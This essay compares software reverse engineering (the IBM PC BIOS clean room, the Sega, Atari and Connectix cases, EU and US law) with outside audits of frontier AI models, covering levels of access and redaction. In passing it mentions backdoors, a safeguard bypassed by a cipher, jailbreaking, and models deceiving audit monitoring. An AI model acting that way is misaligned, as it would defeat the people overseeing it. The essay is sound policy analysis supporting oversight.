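# Reverse Engineering and Forced Disclosure in Software: Lessons for Independent Audits of Frontier AI Models

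## What post-facto interoperability means and what an AI auditor needs

Interoperability is the ability of separately made products to exchange information and use it, as when a phone calls one of another make. Often this works because companies agreed on an open standard beforehand. In post-facto interoperability, one product comes to dominate its market first, its owner keeps the technical details private, and everyone else has to find a way to work with it afterwards. Software makers have faced this since at least the 1980s. Outside auditors of the most capable AI systems are now in a similar position because they must assess a product whose maker decides how much of it they may see. How much the software experience can help them depends on what a rival software maker and an auditor each need to know.

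### Interfaces and specifications

Suppose a small company sells a word processor in a market where nearly everyone uses a larger company's program. Its customers expect to open the letters and contracts that other people saved with the dominant program. A saved document is a sequence of bytes. Some stand for the letters of the text, while others mark where bold type begins or how wide a table column is. The file format is the set of rules for what the bytes mean. If the small company gets a rule wrong, the table is garbled or the file does not open.

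A protocol does the same job for messages that two running machines exchange, such as when the word processor fetches a shared document from an office server. Programs also use function calls to ask other software to draw a window or print a page, and a set of these calls is known as an application programming interface (API). All of these are interfaces, the points where one system exchanges data or commands with another.

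A specification is a written description of an interface, detailed enough for an outsider to build something that works with it. The software's owner may well have one, or at least design notes and comments in the source code, the human-readable version of the program, but buyers get machine code instead. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, quote a technologist's observation that the specification and the programmers' comments are always lost when source code is converted to machine code. Weston (2012), in *Software Interfaces*, argues that unreadable machine code and the limits of reverse engineering have protected software more strongly than copyright normally would.

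"Complete" here means complete enough for practical purposes. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) regard imperfect specifications as unavoidable. They write that when nobody updates the official text, the programs already in use become the standard in its place, including their quirks.

### Why the rival needs the interface and the owner resists

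Post-facto interoperability means making a product work with a dominant system after that system is established, when the system's owner has not agreed to an open standard. Legal and economic writers usually discuss it as reverse engineering for interoperability. Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to work out how it behaves or how it is built.

Interoperability matters because of network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Each contract saved in the dominant format makes a word processor that cannot read that format less useful, so a better program can lose simply because it is incompatible. With platforms such as operating systems and game consoles, developers write for the system with the most customers, and the added programs attract more customers. Samuelson and Scotchmer call the possible result "tipping", in which one interface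 becomes the market standard and its owner becomes a monopolist. A newcomer then has to build both a platform and the programs to run on it, unless it can use the standard interface.

The owner's reluctance has the same source. IBM published the technical specifications of its personal computer, and by the early 1990s it was selling only 23% of the world's IBM-compatible machines. An owner that keeps its interface closed can choose who writes programs for it and require them to write for nobody else. But outside developers may stay away from a closed interface. Sega stopped making consoles after developers declined to tailor games to its Dreamcast and the company lost $420 million in 2000. This risk matters mostly to an owner still looking for customers, and less to a dominant owner that already has them.

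Samuelson and Scotchmer favour allowing rivals to reverse engineer software, although they are most confident of a point in the owners' favour, that lawful reverse engineering reduces the incentive to build platforms. They think taking software apart is slow and expensive enough to leave the first company an adequate return, and that open interfaces bring a wider range of programs and less danger of monopoly. They found the effect on prices ambiguous. Much of their case depends on reverse engineering staying difficult, so it would weaken if copying a program's behaviour became cheap.

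### Four complaints about data from the owner

Sometimes the owner supplies the technical data itself. Rivals have four standard complaints about such data.

1. The owner decides what to release and when. A platform owner may give outside developers less complete information than its own programmers have, and give it later. According to Samuelson and Scotchmer, Microsoft's practices of this kind were an important reason why the US Department of Justice recommended splitting the company in two. An owner can also change the product after releasing the data, so that rival products almost work and customers blame the rivals.
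2. The data comes with patents, fees or conditions. A patent may cover part of an interface even where copyright does not, and a licence may demand royalties or exclusivity. The rival then pays, or takes orders from, the company it competes with.
3. Rivals must copy the original's faults. Other people's files and machines depend on what the dominant product actually does, mistakes included. Engineers call the resulting goal "bug-for-bug compatible". Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Some widely used servers broke off the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty optional field, so the makers of browsers and similar programs had to make sure that it never did.
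4. Those faults then become hard to fix. Once other products rely on a mistake, correcting it breaks them. Workarounds pile up, and established products become harder to maintain and to change.

Complaints 1 and 2 are about the owner's power. Complaints 3 and 4 are less specific to owners, since the TLS fault arose under a public standard that no company controls. Ownership matters more for fixing these problems than for causing them. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that the people who write specifications and the people who build products revise both together. With a private interface, only the owner can do that. The owner may do it faster than a committee would, but rivals can't force it to.

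### Three routes to the information

A rival can study the product without help, accept what the owner offers, or obtain the information by law. The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), which governs copyright in computer programs, is relevant to all three.

Anyone with the right to use a program may observe, study and test it as it runs, without the owner's permission, to work out the ideas behind it. The directive also permits decompilation, which means translating machine code back into a form people can read, when this is indispensable for making an independent program interoperable. This permission does not cover information the owner has already made readily available, so an owner can rule out decompilation by publishing that information. Some companies go further than the law requires and use the clean-room method, which separates the engineers who study the original from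 those who build the new product. The directive leaves competition authorities free to act when a dominant supplier refuses to provide information needed for interoperability.

The routes affect each other, because what an owner offers voluntarily depends a good deal on what outsiders could get without its consent. The directive voids contract terms that forbid the decompilation it permits. Samuelson and Scotchmer report that the main purpose was to give owners a reason to license interface information on reasonable terms. An owner gains less by refusing if rivals can find the information anyway.

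### Frontier models and the four kinds of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier model is a large neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. The weights are the numbers that determine what those calculations produce. A training procedure sets them by running the network on vast amounts of data, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly making slight adjustments to the weights. During training, the developer, the company that trains and controls the model, saves copies of the weights called checkpoints. Checkpoints can behave differently from one another. For example, an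 early one may answer dangerous requests that the released version refuses.

Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private and let customers send inputs and receive outputs through an API. A software company's API could be the secret a rival was trying to uncover. Frontier developers, by contrast, document their APIs openly because they want customers to build on them. How a model will respond to inputs nobody has tried remains unknown. Developers write down how they want a model to behave, but its actual behaviour comes from training, and so far no one has been able to write a specification of it.

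In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety or security claims against evidence and reports a conclusion. How much the auditor can check depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run test questions and to try by hand to provoke harmful answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). White-box access gives the auditor all the weights and activations, as well as the architecture (the design of the network). The auditor can then calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, look for the internal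 mechanism behind a behaviour, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, logs, internal test results, documents and staff. It is separate from white-box access, not a higher level of it, so an auditor could read every document the developer has and still be unable to query the model.

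Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), graded by how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Outside-the-box access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several checkpoints or variants, with safety filters on or off; also logits and reasoning text | Organisation chart, written statements by the company, some non-public information about the audited system | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
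| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with every safeguard removable | Safety documentation, incident records, samples of logs, parts of the training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
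| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records | Several independent teams, short-notice inspections of facilities | Completely new evasion techniques |

In January 2026, they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and very roughly estimated its cost at $300,000 to $600,000 per audit. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

The table's labels are approximate. AAL-1 counts as black-box, but it includes logits (the raw scores behind the model's output probabilities), which the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* lists under grey-box access. The glossary also puts training data under white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as outside-the-box. Their usage is more helpful, because an auditor can have a model's weights without seeing its training data.

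*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and shows how that system would behave in practice. This is compatible with the claim that a rigorous audit needs more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often receive black-box access, limited information that they frequently cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to work.

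Software owners would recognise developers' reasons for limiting access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, that an auditor who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They think safeguards from other industries can probably address all of these concerns.

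Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the weights through a controlled connection but cannot copy them. This safeguard has no close equivalent for interface specifications, because anyone who reads a specification learns its secret, while weights are far too large and opaque to be learned by reading them.

### A working substitute or a true statement

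In the comparison with software, the AI developer corresponds to the owner, the auditor to the rival, and audit evidence to the specification. Each of the three routes also has a counterpart: an auditor can probe a model through its public API, accept the access a developer grants (in some recent cases a desk inside the company), or rely on a law that compels access. Complaint 1 applies almost unchanged, because according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

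The comparison strains at the question of aim. A rival needs a working substitute, and an auditor needs true statements about the original.

The small word-processor company can be wrong about why the dominant program writes a certain byte, as long as the files open. Its customers test the result every day and complain when it fails. But if an auditor reports that a model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack, that claim covers inputs nobody has tried, and an error may not come to light until someone succeeds. Casper and colleagues observe that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers pick them by rules of thumb, and that typical test sets miss failures such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Even with a perfect copy of the model, which would provide white-box access, the auditor would still have to find out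 what the model can do.

The faults that complaint 3 treats as a nuisance for the rival to reproduce are, for an auditor, the findings. Changes to the product are also harder for an auditor to notice. A rival learns of a change when files stop opening, but an audit's conclusion can go out of date with no visible sign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this can happen within days or weeks, so their AAL-2 includes a check that the audited model is the one customers are using.

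An auditor may also need facts that the product does not contain. A rival has no reason to care how the owner's managers reach decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to establish whether a company followed its own rules before releasing a model, which requires records and interviews.

The law can also treat the two aims differently. Under the European Union directive, a person who decompiles a program may use the resulting information only to achieve interoperability, and may share it only where interoperability requires it. On that wording, an auditor who decompiled a program to publish a safety finding could not rely on the permission that protects a rival. The separate right to observe and test a running program is not limited to interoperability, but it covers only what a user can learn by running the program.

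## The IBM PC BIOS: copying a system's behaviour without copying its code

IBM launched its Personal Computer in August 1981, using mostly parts and software that anyone could buy. Intel supplied the processor, and Microsoft supplied the operating system, which it could also license to other companies as MS-DOS. IBM wrote and owned one piece of software in the machine, the Basic Input/Output System (BIOS), which was stored in a read-only memory (ROM) chip on the main circuit board. A company that wanted to sell a compatible computer needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's. The companies that wrote their own used what became known as the clean-room method.

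### What the BIOS did

When the computer started, the BIOS checked the hardware and loaded the operating system from disk. It also contained small routines for basic jobs such as reading a disk, detecting a key press or displaying text. *Send in the Clones* (2014), a history of the early clones, explains that MS-DOS and many applications called these routines constantly. Those programs would fail on a machine whose BIOS routines behaved differently.

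To use a routine, a program put its request into the processor's registers (small storage slots) and triggered a software interrupt, an instruction that makes the processor run a numbered routine and then return. A specification entry for the call that reads a floppy disk would look roughly like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Call | Interrupt 13 (hexadecimal) with the value 2 in register AH |
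| Inputs | AL: number of sectors to read; CH: track; CL: first sector; DH: side of the disk; DL: drive; ES:BX: memory address for the data |
| Output on success | Data at that address; carry flag (a one-bit signal) set to 0; AH set to 0 |
| Output on failure | Carry flag set to 1; error code in AH |
| Some error codes (hexadecimal) | 04: sector not found; 10: data failed its checksum; 80: drive did not respond |
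| Quirk | The routine does not wait for the drive motor to reach full speed before reading, so a program should retry three times before it trusts an error |

A programmer could write a working routine from this entry without seeing any of IBM's code. The error codes mattered as much as the successful reads, because some copy-protected programs deliberately read a damaged sector and refused to run unless they got the expected error.

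### Copying the chip or writing a new one

Copying the contents of a ROM chip was easy, and for a while it was unclear whether this was legal. Franklin, which sold a clone of the Apple II computer, admitted copying Apple's chips and argued that copyright did not cover code that people could not read. A US appeals court rejected the argument in August 1983.

In early 1984 IBM accused two makers of compatible PCs, Eagle Computer and Corona Data Systems, of copying its BIOS. *Send in the Clones* treats both companies as having simply copied it. Farquhar's *Eagle Computer* gives a milder account, in which Eagle reverse-engineered the BIOS but did not use a clean room. IBM settled with both companies, according to Kneale (1985) in *IBM Competitors Scramble to Produce Clones of Firm's Personal Computer AT*, so no court ruled on the accusations.

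According to Farquhar, Eagle paid IBM nothing but had to withdraw its machines until it had a new BIOS. Two months later it posted a quarterly loss of $7 million to $9 million, and it never made a quarterly profit again. He also attributes Eagle's decline to the death of its chief executive and to new competition. Corona fared better and shipped 48,100 business computers in 1984, according to *Corona Rides Out Computer Crisis but Challenges Remain* in the Los Angeles Times.

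Compaq, founded in February 1982, wrote its own BIOS and announced its first computer that November. According to Cringely's *Clones*, the BIOS took fifteen senior programmers several months and cost $1 million. Compaq's sales in its first year were $111 million.

Phoenix Technologies wrote a compatible BIOS too, but sold it to other manufacturers instead of building computers. Farquhar gives the licence fee as $290,000 in 1984. Kneale reports that by April 1985 fifteen computer makers had agreed to buy Phoenix's imitation of the internal software in the PC AT, a more powerful machine that IBM had unveiled eight months earlier. IBM later offered its own BIOS for licence, through Phoenix according to Tech Monitor.

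### The clean-room method step by step

Keeping the readers apart from the builders takes six steps.

1. **Reading.** One team studies the original and works out what each part does. Rod Canion, a founder of Compaq, described this step to the Internet History Podcast, in *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*. One person read IBM's code, which Canion compared to reading hieroglyphics.
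2. **Writing the specification.** The readers describe what every routine does, in entries like the one above, without including any of the code.
3. **Legal review.** A lawyer checks the specification and removes anything taken from the original, such as a line of code that a reader quoted for convenience.
4. **Building.** People who have never seen the original write new code from the specification alone. Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. Phoenix chose a programmer who had worked with a Texas Instruments processor and had no experience of Intel's.
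5. **Keeping records.** The two teams communicate in writing, so that the company can later show a court everything that passed between them. Phoenix kept such a record, and backed its BIOS with a $2 million insurance policy.
6. **Testing.** The company runs existing software on the new machine and corrects whatever fails. Compaq worked through the thirty biggest applications on the market. The Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet and Microsoft Flight Simulator gave the most trouble, and became standard tests for the whole industry.

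Accounts conflict on how Compaq learned what IBM's code did. Canion remembers someone reading the code. Cringely and *Send in the Clones* describe programmers who avoided the code and inferred each routine's behaviour from its inputs and outputs. Canion was there, which gives his account some weight. Both versions could also be partly right, if one person drafted the specification from the code and a larger team corrected it against real programs.

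Accounts conflict more sharply over Columbia Data Products, which sold an IBM-compatible computer before Compaq did. The Computer History Museum, in an exhibit also titled *Send in the Clones*, credits Columbia with using a clean room. But David Bradley, the engineer who wrote IBM's BIOS, told Thomsen in *IBM PC*, a 2021 interview, that the early machines from Columbia and Eagle were line-for-line copies. Good records would settle a disagreement like this one.

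### Clean-room code as evidence in NEC v. Intel

NEC v. Intel, which ended in 1989, was the first US trial in which a court accepted a clean-room argument. The case concerned microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor that help to run it. Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying the microcode of Intel's 8086 and 8088 chips (the IBM PC used the 8088) for NEC's V20 and V30.

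NEC had not developed its microcode in a strict clean room, but it arranged one for the trial. An engineer was given the hardware, but neither company's microcode, and had to write his own. Tech Monitor reported from the hearings that NEC found the result very similar to Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences.

Compaq had used a clean room to avoid copying, whereas NEC used one as an experimental control. If an engineer who has never seen Intel's microcode writes something similar, the hardware probably allows few ways to write it, so a resemblance between NEC's microcode and Intel's is weak evidence of copying.

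Tech Monitor reported that Judge William Gray ruled that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had failed to prove infringement. SmarterMSP, a trade blog, quotes the ruling as calling the clean-room work "persuasive evidence" that NEC had not infringed. Gray also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some of its licensees had sold chips without copyright notices, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

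The method is still in use, and the Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Use of Clean Rooms* (2025) is a guide to it for lawyers. In disputes over console games, US courts took up the separate question of whether a company may take a program apart to read it.

### Why it worked for the BIOS, and where it gave no protection

The BIOS was small enough for one person to read in full. Bradley had to fit it into 8 kilobytes, and *The IBM PC BIOS and Intel ISIS-II* (OS/2 Museum) describes its source code as a single, remarkably straightforward file. The list of calls was finite. A call with the same inputs, on hardware in the same state, gave the same result each time, so an entry in the specification stayed correct once someone had checked it.

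IBM had also published the full code listing in its technical manual. Cringely calls this a trap, meant to make it hard for any rival to claim that it had never seen the code. Bradley says that IBM had no time to write a proper manual of the machine's architecture and wanted other companies to make products for the PC. He says he did not expect clones, and he estimates that the manual saved a clone maker only about two months. Bradley stresses that he was not an executive, but his account fits the fact that IBM developed the PC in a year. Whatever IBM's motive, the listing made the readers' job easier, but it also made it harder to find programmers who had not seen the code.

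Compatibility was also easy to test, since anyone could buy Lotus 1-2-3 and see whether it ran on a clone. A month after IBM sued, Eagle Computer (1984) published a long list of programs that it or their makers had tested on its machines. The list was evidence of compatibility but did not show whether Eagle had copied IBM's code.

The Apple II was harder to clone than the PC. Programmers had used its ROM in so many undocumented ways that a clone had to reproduce every quirk, including the exact time each call took. After losing in court, Franklin wrote new ROMs that were much less compatible than the copied ones, and it left the business within a few years. A later clone, VTech's Laser 128, did succeed. A PC clone could differ more from the original because IBM had designed the PC for a range of different hardware.

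The main weakness of the clean-room method is that it doesn't protect against patent claims. Copyright protects the code as written, so a company can defend itself by showing that it wrote its own, but a patent protects the invention, and a company can infringe one without having seen the original. Bradley considers IBM's patents a much stronger protection than the BIOS. He counts about eleven that covered much of the PC, and clone makers needed licences for them. IBM licensed its patents cheaply in the early 1980s and raised its fees later in the decade. The early fees may have been low because of an antitrust case over IBM's mainframe computers, though Bradley is unsure. Compaq's success therefore depended partly on IBM's willingness to license. NEC had a patent agreement with Intel.

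### An information barrier for audits

A frontier model meets hardly any of these conditions. Nobody can read through its weights or try all its possible inputs, and it can give different answers to the same question. There is also no equivalent of Lotus 1-2-3 to test whether a description of its behaviour is right. Auditors therefore can't write a comparable specification, but they might still divide the work between separate teams, as the BIOS cloners did.

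Inspectors would take the place of Compaq's reader, using white-box and outside-the-box access and writing up what they found. A reviewer would remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, and the public would receive the rest. This would complement the controlled connection that Casper and colleagues describe, which stops auditors from copying the weights but not from remembering what they learn.

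The person who read IBM's code for Compaq was not allowed to write the new code, and inspectors could agree not to work for a rival developer for some period. That would address the worry, reported by Charnock and colleagues, that auditors carry know-how from one developer to another, but it would also shrink the pool of inspectors. Phoenix needed a programmer who knew nothing of IBM's code, and had to look beyond those who worked with Intel chips to find one. An inspector, however, has to know a lot about frontier models, and many people with that knowledge are likely to work for developers or want to.

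The harder problem is deciding who does the reviewing. In the BIOS case, Compaq's own lawyers set the rules, and IBM had no say in what the specification contained. The lawyers had reason to be neither too lax nor too strict, because letting IBM's code through risked a lawsuit, while cutting too much made programs crash, which Compaq soon noticed.

If the inspected company does the reviewing, only one of those pressures remains. The company suffers if a secret leaks, but it loses little by deleting too much, and it gains if the deleted passage was embarrassing. Public readers of the report have no program to run that would crash and reveal that something is missing.

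Suppose inspectors find that a model's safeguard against weapons questions fails whenever the user writes in a certain cipher. They have a good reason to withhold the name of the cipher. But the developer could argue for also deleting the finding that the safeguard fails, since publishing it would encourage people to look for the cipher. Copyright law gave Compaq's lawyers a usable distinction between IBM's code, which they had to keep out, and the function of that code, which was all the builders needed. An audit has no such convenient distinction, because the developer may want to keep the system's behaviour itself secret.

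It would be better for the developer to propose deletions and for someone else to decide on them, perhaps a lawyer working for the auditor or a regulator. The developer needs to be consulted because it knows best which details a competitor could use, but it should have no power over the conclusion. The report should also show where text was deleted and state whether the deletions affect the conclusion. Phoenix's records only had to prove that nothing forbidden had reached the programmer, but an audit's records would also have to show what the reviewer held back and at whose request. How close the current pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic come to this arrangement depends on their redaction terms.

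Even with a fair reviewer, the public would know less than Compaq's programmers, who received a full specification and could test it by building from it. The public would have to take much of the evidence on trust. NEC's experiment suggests a partial remedy, in which a second team gets the same access as the first and reaches its own conclusion without seeing the first team's findings. This might nearly double the cost, and both teams could still miss something the developer had hidden. But if the teams agreed, there would be more reason to think the conclusion came from the evidence rather than from one team's dealings with the developer.

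## Console games, licence terms and AI terms of service: what outsiders may examine without permission

IBM had printed its BIOS code in a manual, so clone makers could read it without extracting it from a chip. Game console makers published no such code, so an outside company that wanted to learn how a console worked had to copy the owner's code and translate it into readable form. Copyright law gives the owner control over copying, but in 1992 two US appeals courts decided that this kind of copying could be lawful. Both courts assumed that the outsider had a copy of the program to study, and someone testing a frontier model through its API doesn't have one.

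### What Accolade copied from Sega

Accolade, a maker of computer games, wanted to sell them for Sega's Genesis console. It considered taking a licence, but Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. So Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges and worked out the interface itself. Its engineers wired a decompiler into the console's circuits, printed the translated code of the three games and looked for the parts they had in common. Then they loaded the code back into a computer, changed it and studied the results. They wrote a manual that, by their account, described what a compatible game had to do and contained none of Sega's code. Accolade then used the manual to adapt its games for the Genesis.

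Sega then announced a new Genesis console that ran a cartridge only if it found the letters S-E-G-A in a certain place. Accolade's engineers had already noticed these bytes in every Sega game, and one had warned in a memo that some future device might require them. Accolade added them to its own games, each at least 500,000 bytes long, in a header of 20 to 25 bytes that it said was the only Sega code it reused. The letters also made the console display a message falsely stating that Sega had produced or licensed the game. Sega sued for trademark and copyright infringement, and a trial judge ordered Accolade to stop selling the games.

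The appeals court reversed that order. Reinhardt (1992), writing for the court in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, agreed with Sega that the printouts and working files were copies, and that making them could infringe copyright even if the final product contained none of the copied code. Accolade therefore needed a defence, and the court accepted fair use, the US rule under which judges weigh four factors to decide whether to excuse unauthorised copying.

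- **Purpose of the copying.** Accolade wanted to make money, but it copied the code only to study what the console required. Its work also gave the public more games.
- **Nature of the work.** Copyright protects the way a program is written and not the functions it performs. In a console game both are locked up in machine code, so nobody can study the functions without copying the protected part too.
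- **Amount copied.** Accolade copied whole programs. This counted against it, though only slightly, because so little ended up in its games.
- **Effect on the market.** Accolade became a competitor, but its games did not replace Sega's. People who buy one sports game may well buy another.

The decision rested mainly on the second factor. Reinhardt reasoned that if disassembly were always unlawful, a company could gain a monopoly over a program's functions simply by distributing it in a form people cannot read. Patent law can grant such a monopoly, but only under stricter standards, and Sega had no patent on the Genesis.

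The argument depends on there being no other way to get the information. The trial judge thought Accolade could have peeled open the chips or used a clean room. Peeling open a chip gives only a diagram of the same unreadable code. The appeals court pointed out that programmers in a clean room need a specification, and that Accolade could get one only by disassembly.

Sega had also shown the trial judge two cartridges that ran on the new console without displaying the message. It said the change cost about fifty cents, but it would not let Accolade's engineers see the method. The appeals court asked whether another method was known or readily available to rivals, so one that only Sega knew did not help its case.

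In *Sega v. Accolade*, the court held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach the parts of a program that copyright does not protect and the person has a legitimate reason for seeking access to them. Accolade's reason was compatibility, but the court's wording covers other legitimate reasons, so a safety auditor with a lawful copy of a program could plausibly rely on the ruling.

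### Atari's false statement and Connectix's repeated copies

A few weeks earlier, another appeals court had taken the same view of reverse engineering, although the reverse engineer, Atari, lost that case. Nintendo's console contained a lock chip, and each authorised cartridge contained a matching key chip. Atari tried to work out the key by monitoring the signals between the two chips and then examining peeled chips under a microscope. Both attempts failed, and Atari took a licence that limited it to five new games a year. In early 1988 its lawyer told the US Copyright Office, which keeps copies of registered works, that Atari was being sued over the chips' program and needed a copy for its defence. No such lawsuit existed. Atari used the copy to correct errors in its microscope transcription, then wrote its own key program.

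Rader (1992), in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, held that Atari could take apart chips it rightfully possessed to understand them. But fair use requires an authorised copy, and the copy Atari got from the Copyright Office wasn't one. Atari's key program was also suspiciously similar to Nintendo's. It contained equivalents of instructions that played no part in unlocking the console, including some that Nintendo had deleted in 1987. Atari said it had kept them in case a future console checked for them, but the court found this too speculative. An auditor who worked from leaked model weights would probably be in Atari's position, even with a good reason for examining them.

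In the third case, Connectix wrote a program that let a Macintosh computer play games made for Sony's PlayStation. Its engineers copied the PlayStation's BIOS from a console the company had bought, ran it on simulated hardware and watched the signals passing in and out. When they could not learn enough this way, they disassembled parts of the code. Connectix had asked Sony for technical help, but Sony had refused.

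Sony argued that most of the copying was unnecessary, because the engineers made a new copy every time they switched on their computers when they could have disassembled the whole BIOS once and worked from that. Canby (2000), in *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation*, replied that only the method has to be necessary, not each use of it, and that judges should not supervise engineers' choices in such detail. He also refused to separate studying a program from using it to develop a new one, because reverse engineering goes back and forth between the two. He noted that reading the documentation is the least effective way to learn about a program, since manuals often misdescribe the product.

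### The European rule and its limits

The European Union directive on computer programs gives similar permission. Article 5(3) allows people to observe and test a running program, and Article 6 gives a narrower right to decompile for interoperability. Besides the limits already described, a person may decompile only the parts needed for that purpose, and may not use the results to produce a program substantially similar in expression. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes away either right. Accolade's conduct would probably have qualified under Article 6, but a safety investigation would not.

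The EU's Court of Justice recognised a second reason for decompiling in *Top System v. Belgian State* (2021). Top System had licensed software to a Belgian government agency, which decompiled part of it to switch off a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, and need not meet Article 6's conditions. SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021) notes that the case arose under the directive's 1991 predecessor, whose relevant provisions are essentially the same as the current ones.

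This permission comes from Article 5(1), which Article 8 does not protect from contract terms in the same way. According to the law firm Wiggin, a licence cannot ban error correction but can regulate how the purchaser decompiles. The purchaser may use the results only to correct the errors. *Top System* is therefore of limited help to auditors, who usually want to report a fault and often have no power to fix it.

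### How contracts and digital locks narrowed the US permission

Fair use is a defence against a copyright claim. It does not clearly protect someone who has promised not to reverse engineer, and US law has no equivalent of Article 8. After the Sega decision, EDUCAUSE's *Decompilation as a "Fair Use" of Copyrighted Programs* predicted that software companies might rely more on signed licences, though in practice the licences did not need signatures.

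Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software, with a licence in the package that forbade reverse engineering. A competitor, Baystate, obtained copies and soon brought out a product with many of the same features. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) a federal appeals court upheld that part of the verdict, reasoning that people may give up by contract what fair use would have allowed. Judge Rader, who had written the Atari decision, wrote the opinion. Judge Dyk dissented, arguing that if a non-negotiable form in the box is enough to waive fair use, any copyright owner can abolish fair use for its own product by printing one. His objection seems right as policy, since the Sega court was worried about owners giving themselves monopolies that Congress had withheld.

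Congress had meanwhile added a second restriction in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. One permanent exception lets a person who has lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of a program circumvent such a measure to find what is needed for interoperability, provided this does not infringe copyright. Another covers security testing, but the tester must have authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer, which is the developer if a model runs on the developer's own machines.

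*Davidson v. Jung* (2005) involved both restrictions. Davidson, trading as Blizzard, sold games that people could play against each other on its online service, Battle.net. Volunteers studied how the games communicated with the service and wrote a free replacement for it. They had clicked to accept terms that forbade reverse engineering, and the appeals court held them to those terms. It also found that they had violated section 1201. Battle.net checked that each player's copy of a game had a valid key, but the volunteers' server did not. Because pirated games worked on that server, the court refused the volunteers the interoperability exception. They had asked Blizzard for the information needed to check keys, and Blizzard had declined. Accolade might also have lost if the cartridges it studied had come with the same terms and its case had been heard in 2005.

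Every three years, the US Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions to section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress then adopts them. One exemption protects good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, or on systems whose owner or operator agrees. Nobody opposed its renewal (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), and the researchers who requested it cited work on flaws in voting machines, smartphones and equipment used by the financial industry. NTIA (2024), the US Department of Commerce agency that advises on the exemptions, said it remained deeply concerned about companies using access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as resisting research that might reveal flaws in their products.

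### An API customer has no copy

The engineers at Accolade, Atari and Connectix all had the owner's code in hardware they had bought. A customer who uses a frontier model through an API cannot use a right to disassemble a lawful copy, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. Rader's rule requires an authorised copy, and Articles 5(3) and 6 of the European directive both refer to a person with a right to use one. A court ruling that anyone may reverse engineer a model for safety purposes would not give an auditor a copy of the model.

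In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, observed that it is unclear whether users of a hosted system ever access the model, because other programs may relay messages between the user and the model. She added that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative models.

Accolade needed a fair use defence because it copied Sega's code. An auditor who only asks a model questions doesn't copy the model, so has much less need of that defence. The obstacles for API customers who want to investigate are their contract and the developer's power to close their accounts, not copyright.

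Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because an auditor can run them privately, without an account that anyone could suspend. Researchers who petitioned the Copyright Office cited evidence that this was why independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models.

### What the developers' terms forbid

Several developers prohibit reverse engineering, and some also prohibit common methods of safety testing. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its models or get around its rate limits or safety measures. Anthropic's commercial terms that year prohibited reverse engineering or duplicating its services. Google's general terms prohibited jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should have blocked), except in Google's own testing programmes.

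OpenAI's restriction on reverse engineering does not apply where the law does not allow it. This exception would matter to a European who had a copy of a program, because Article 8 overrides the contract, but it probably does little for someone who has only an account.

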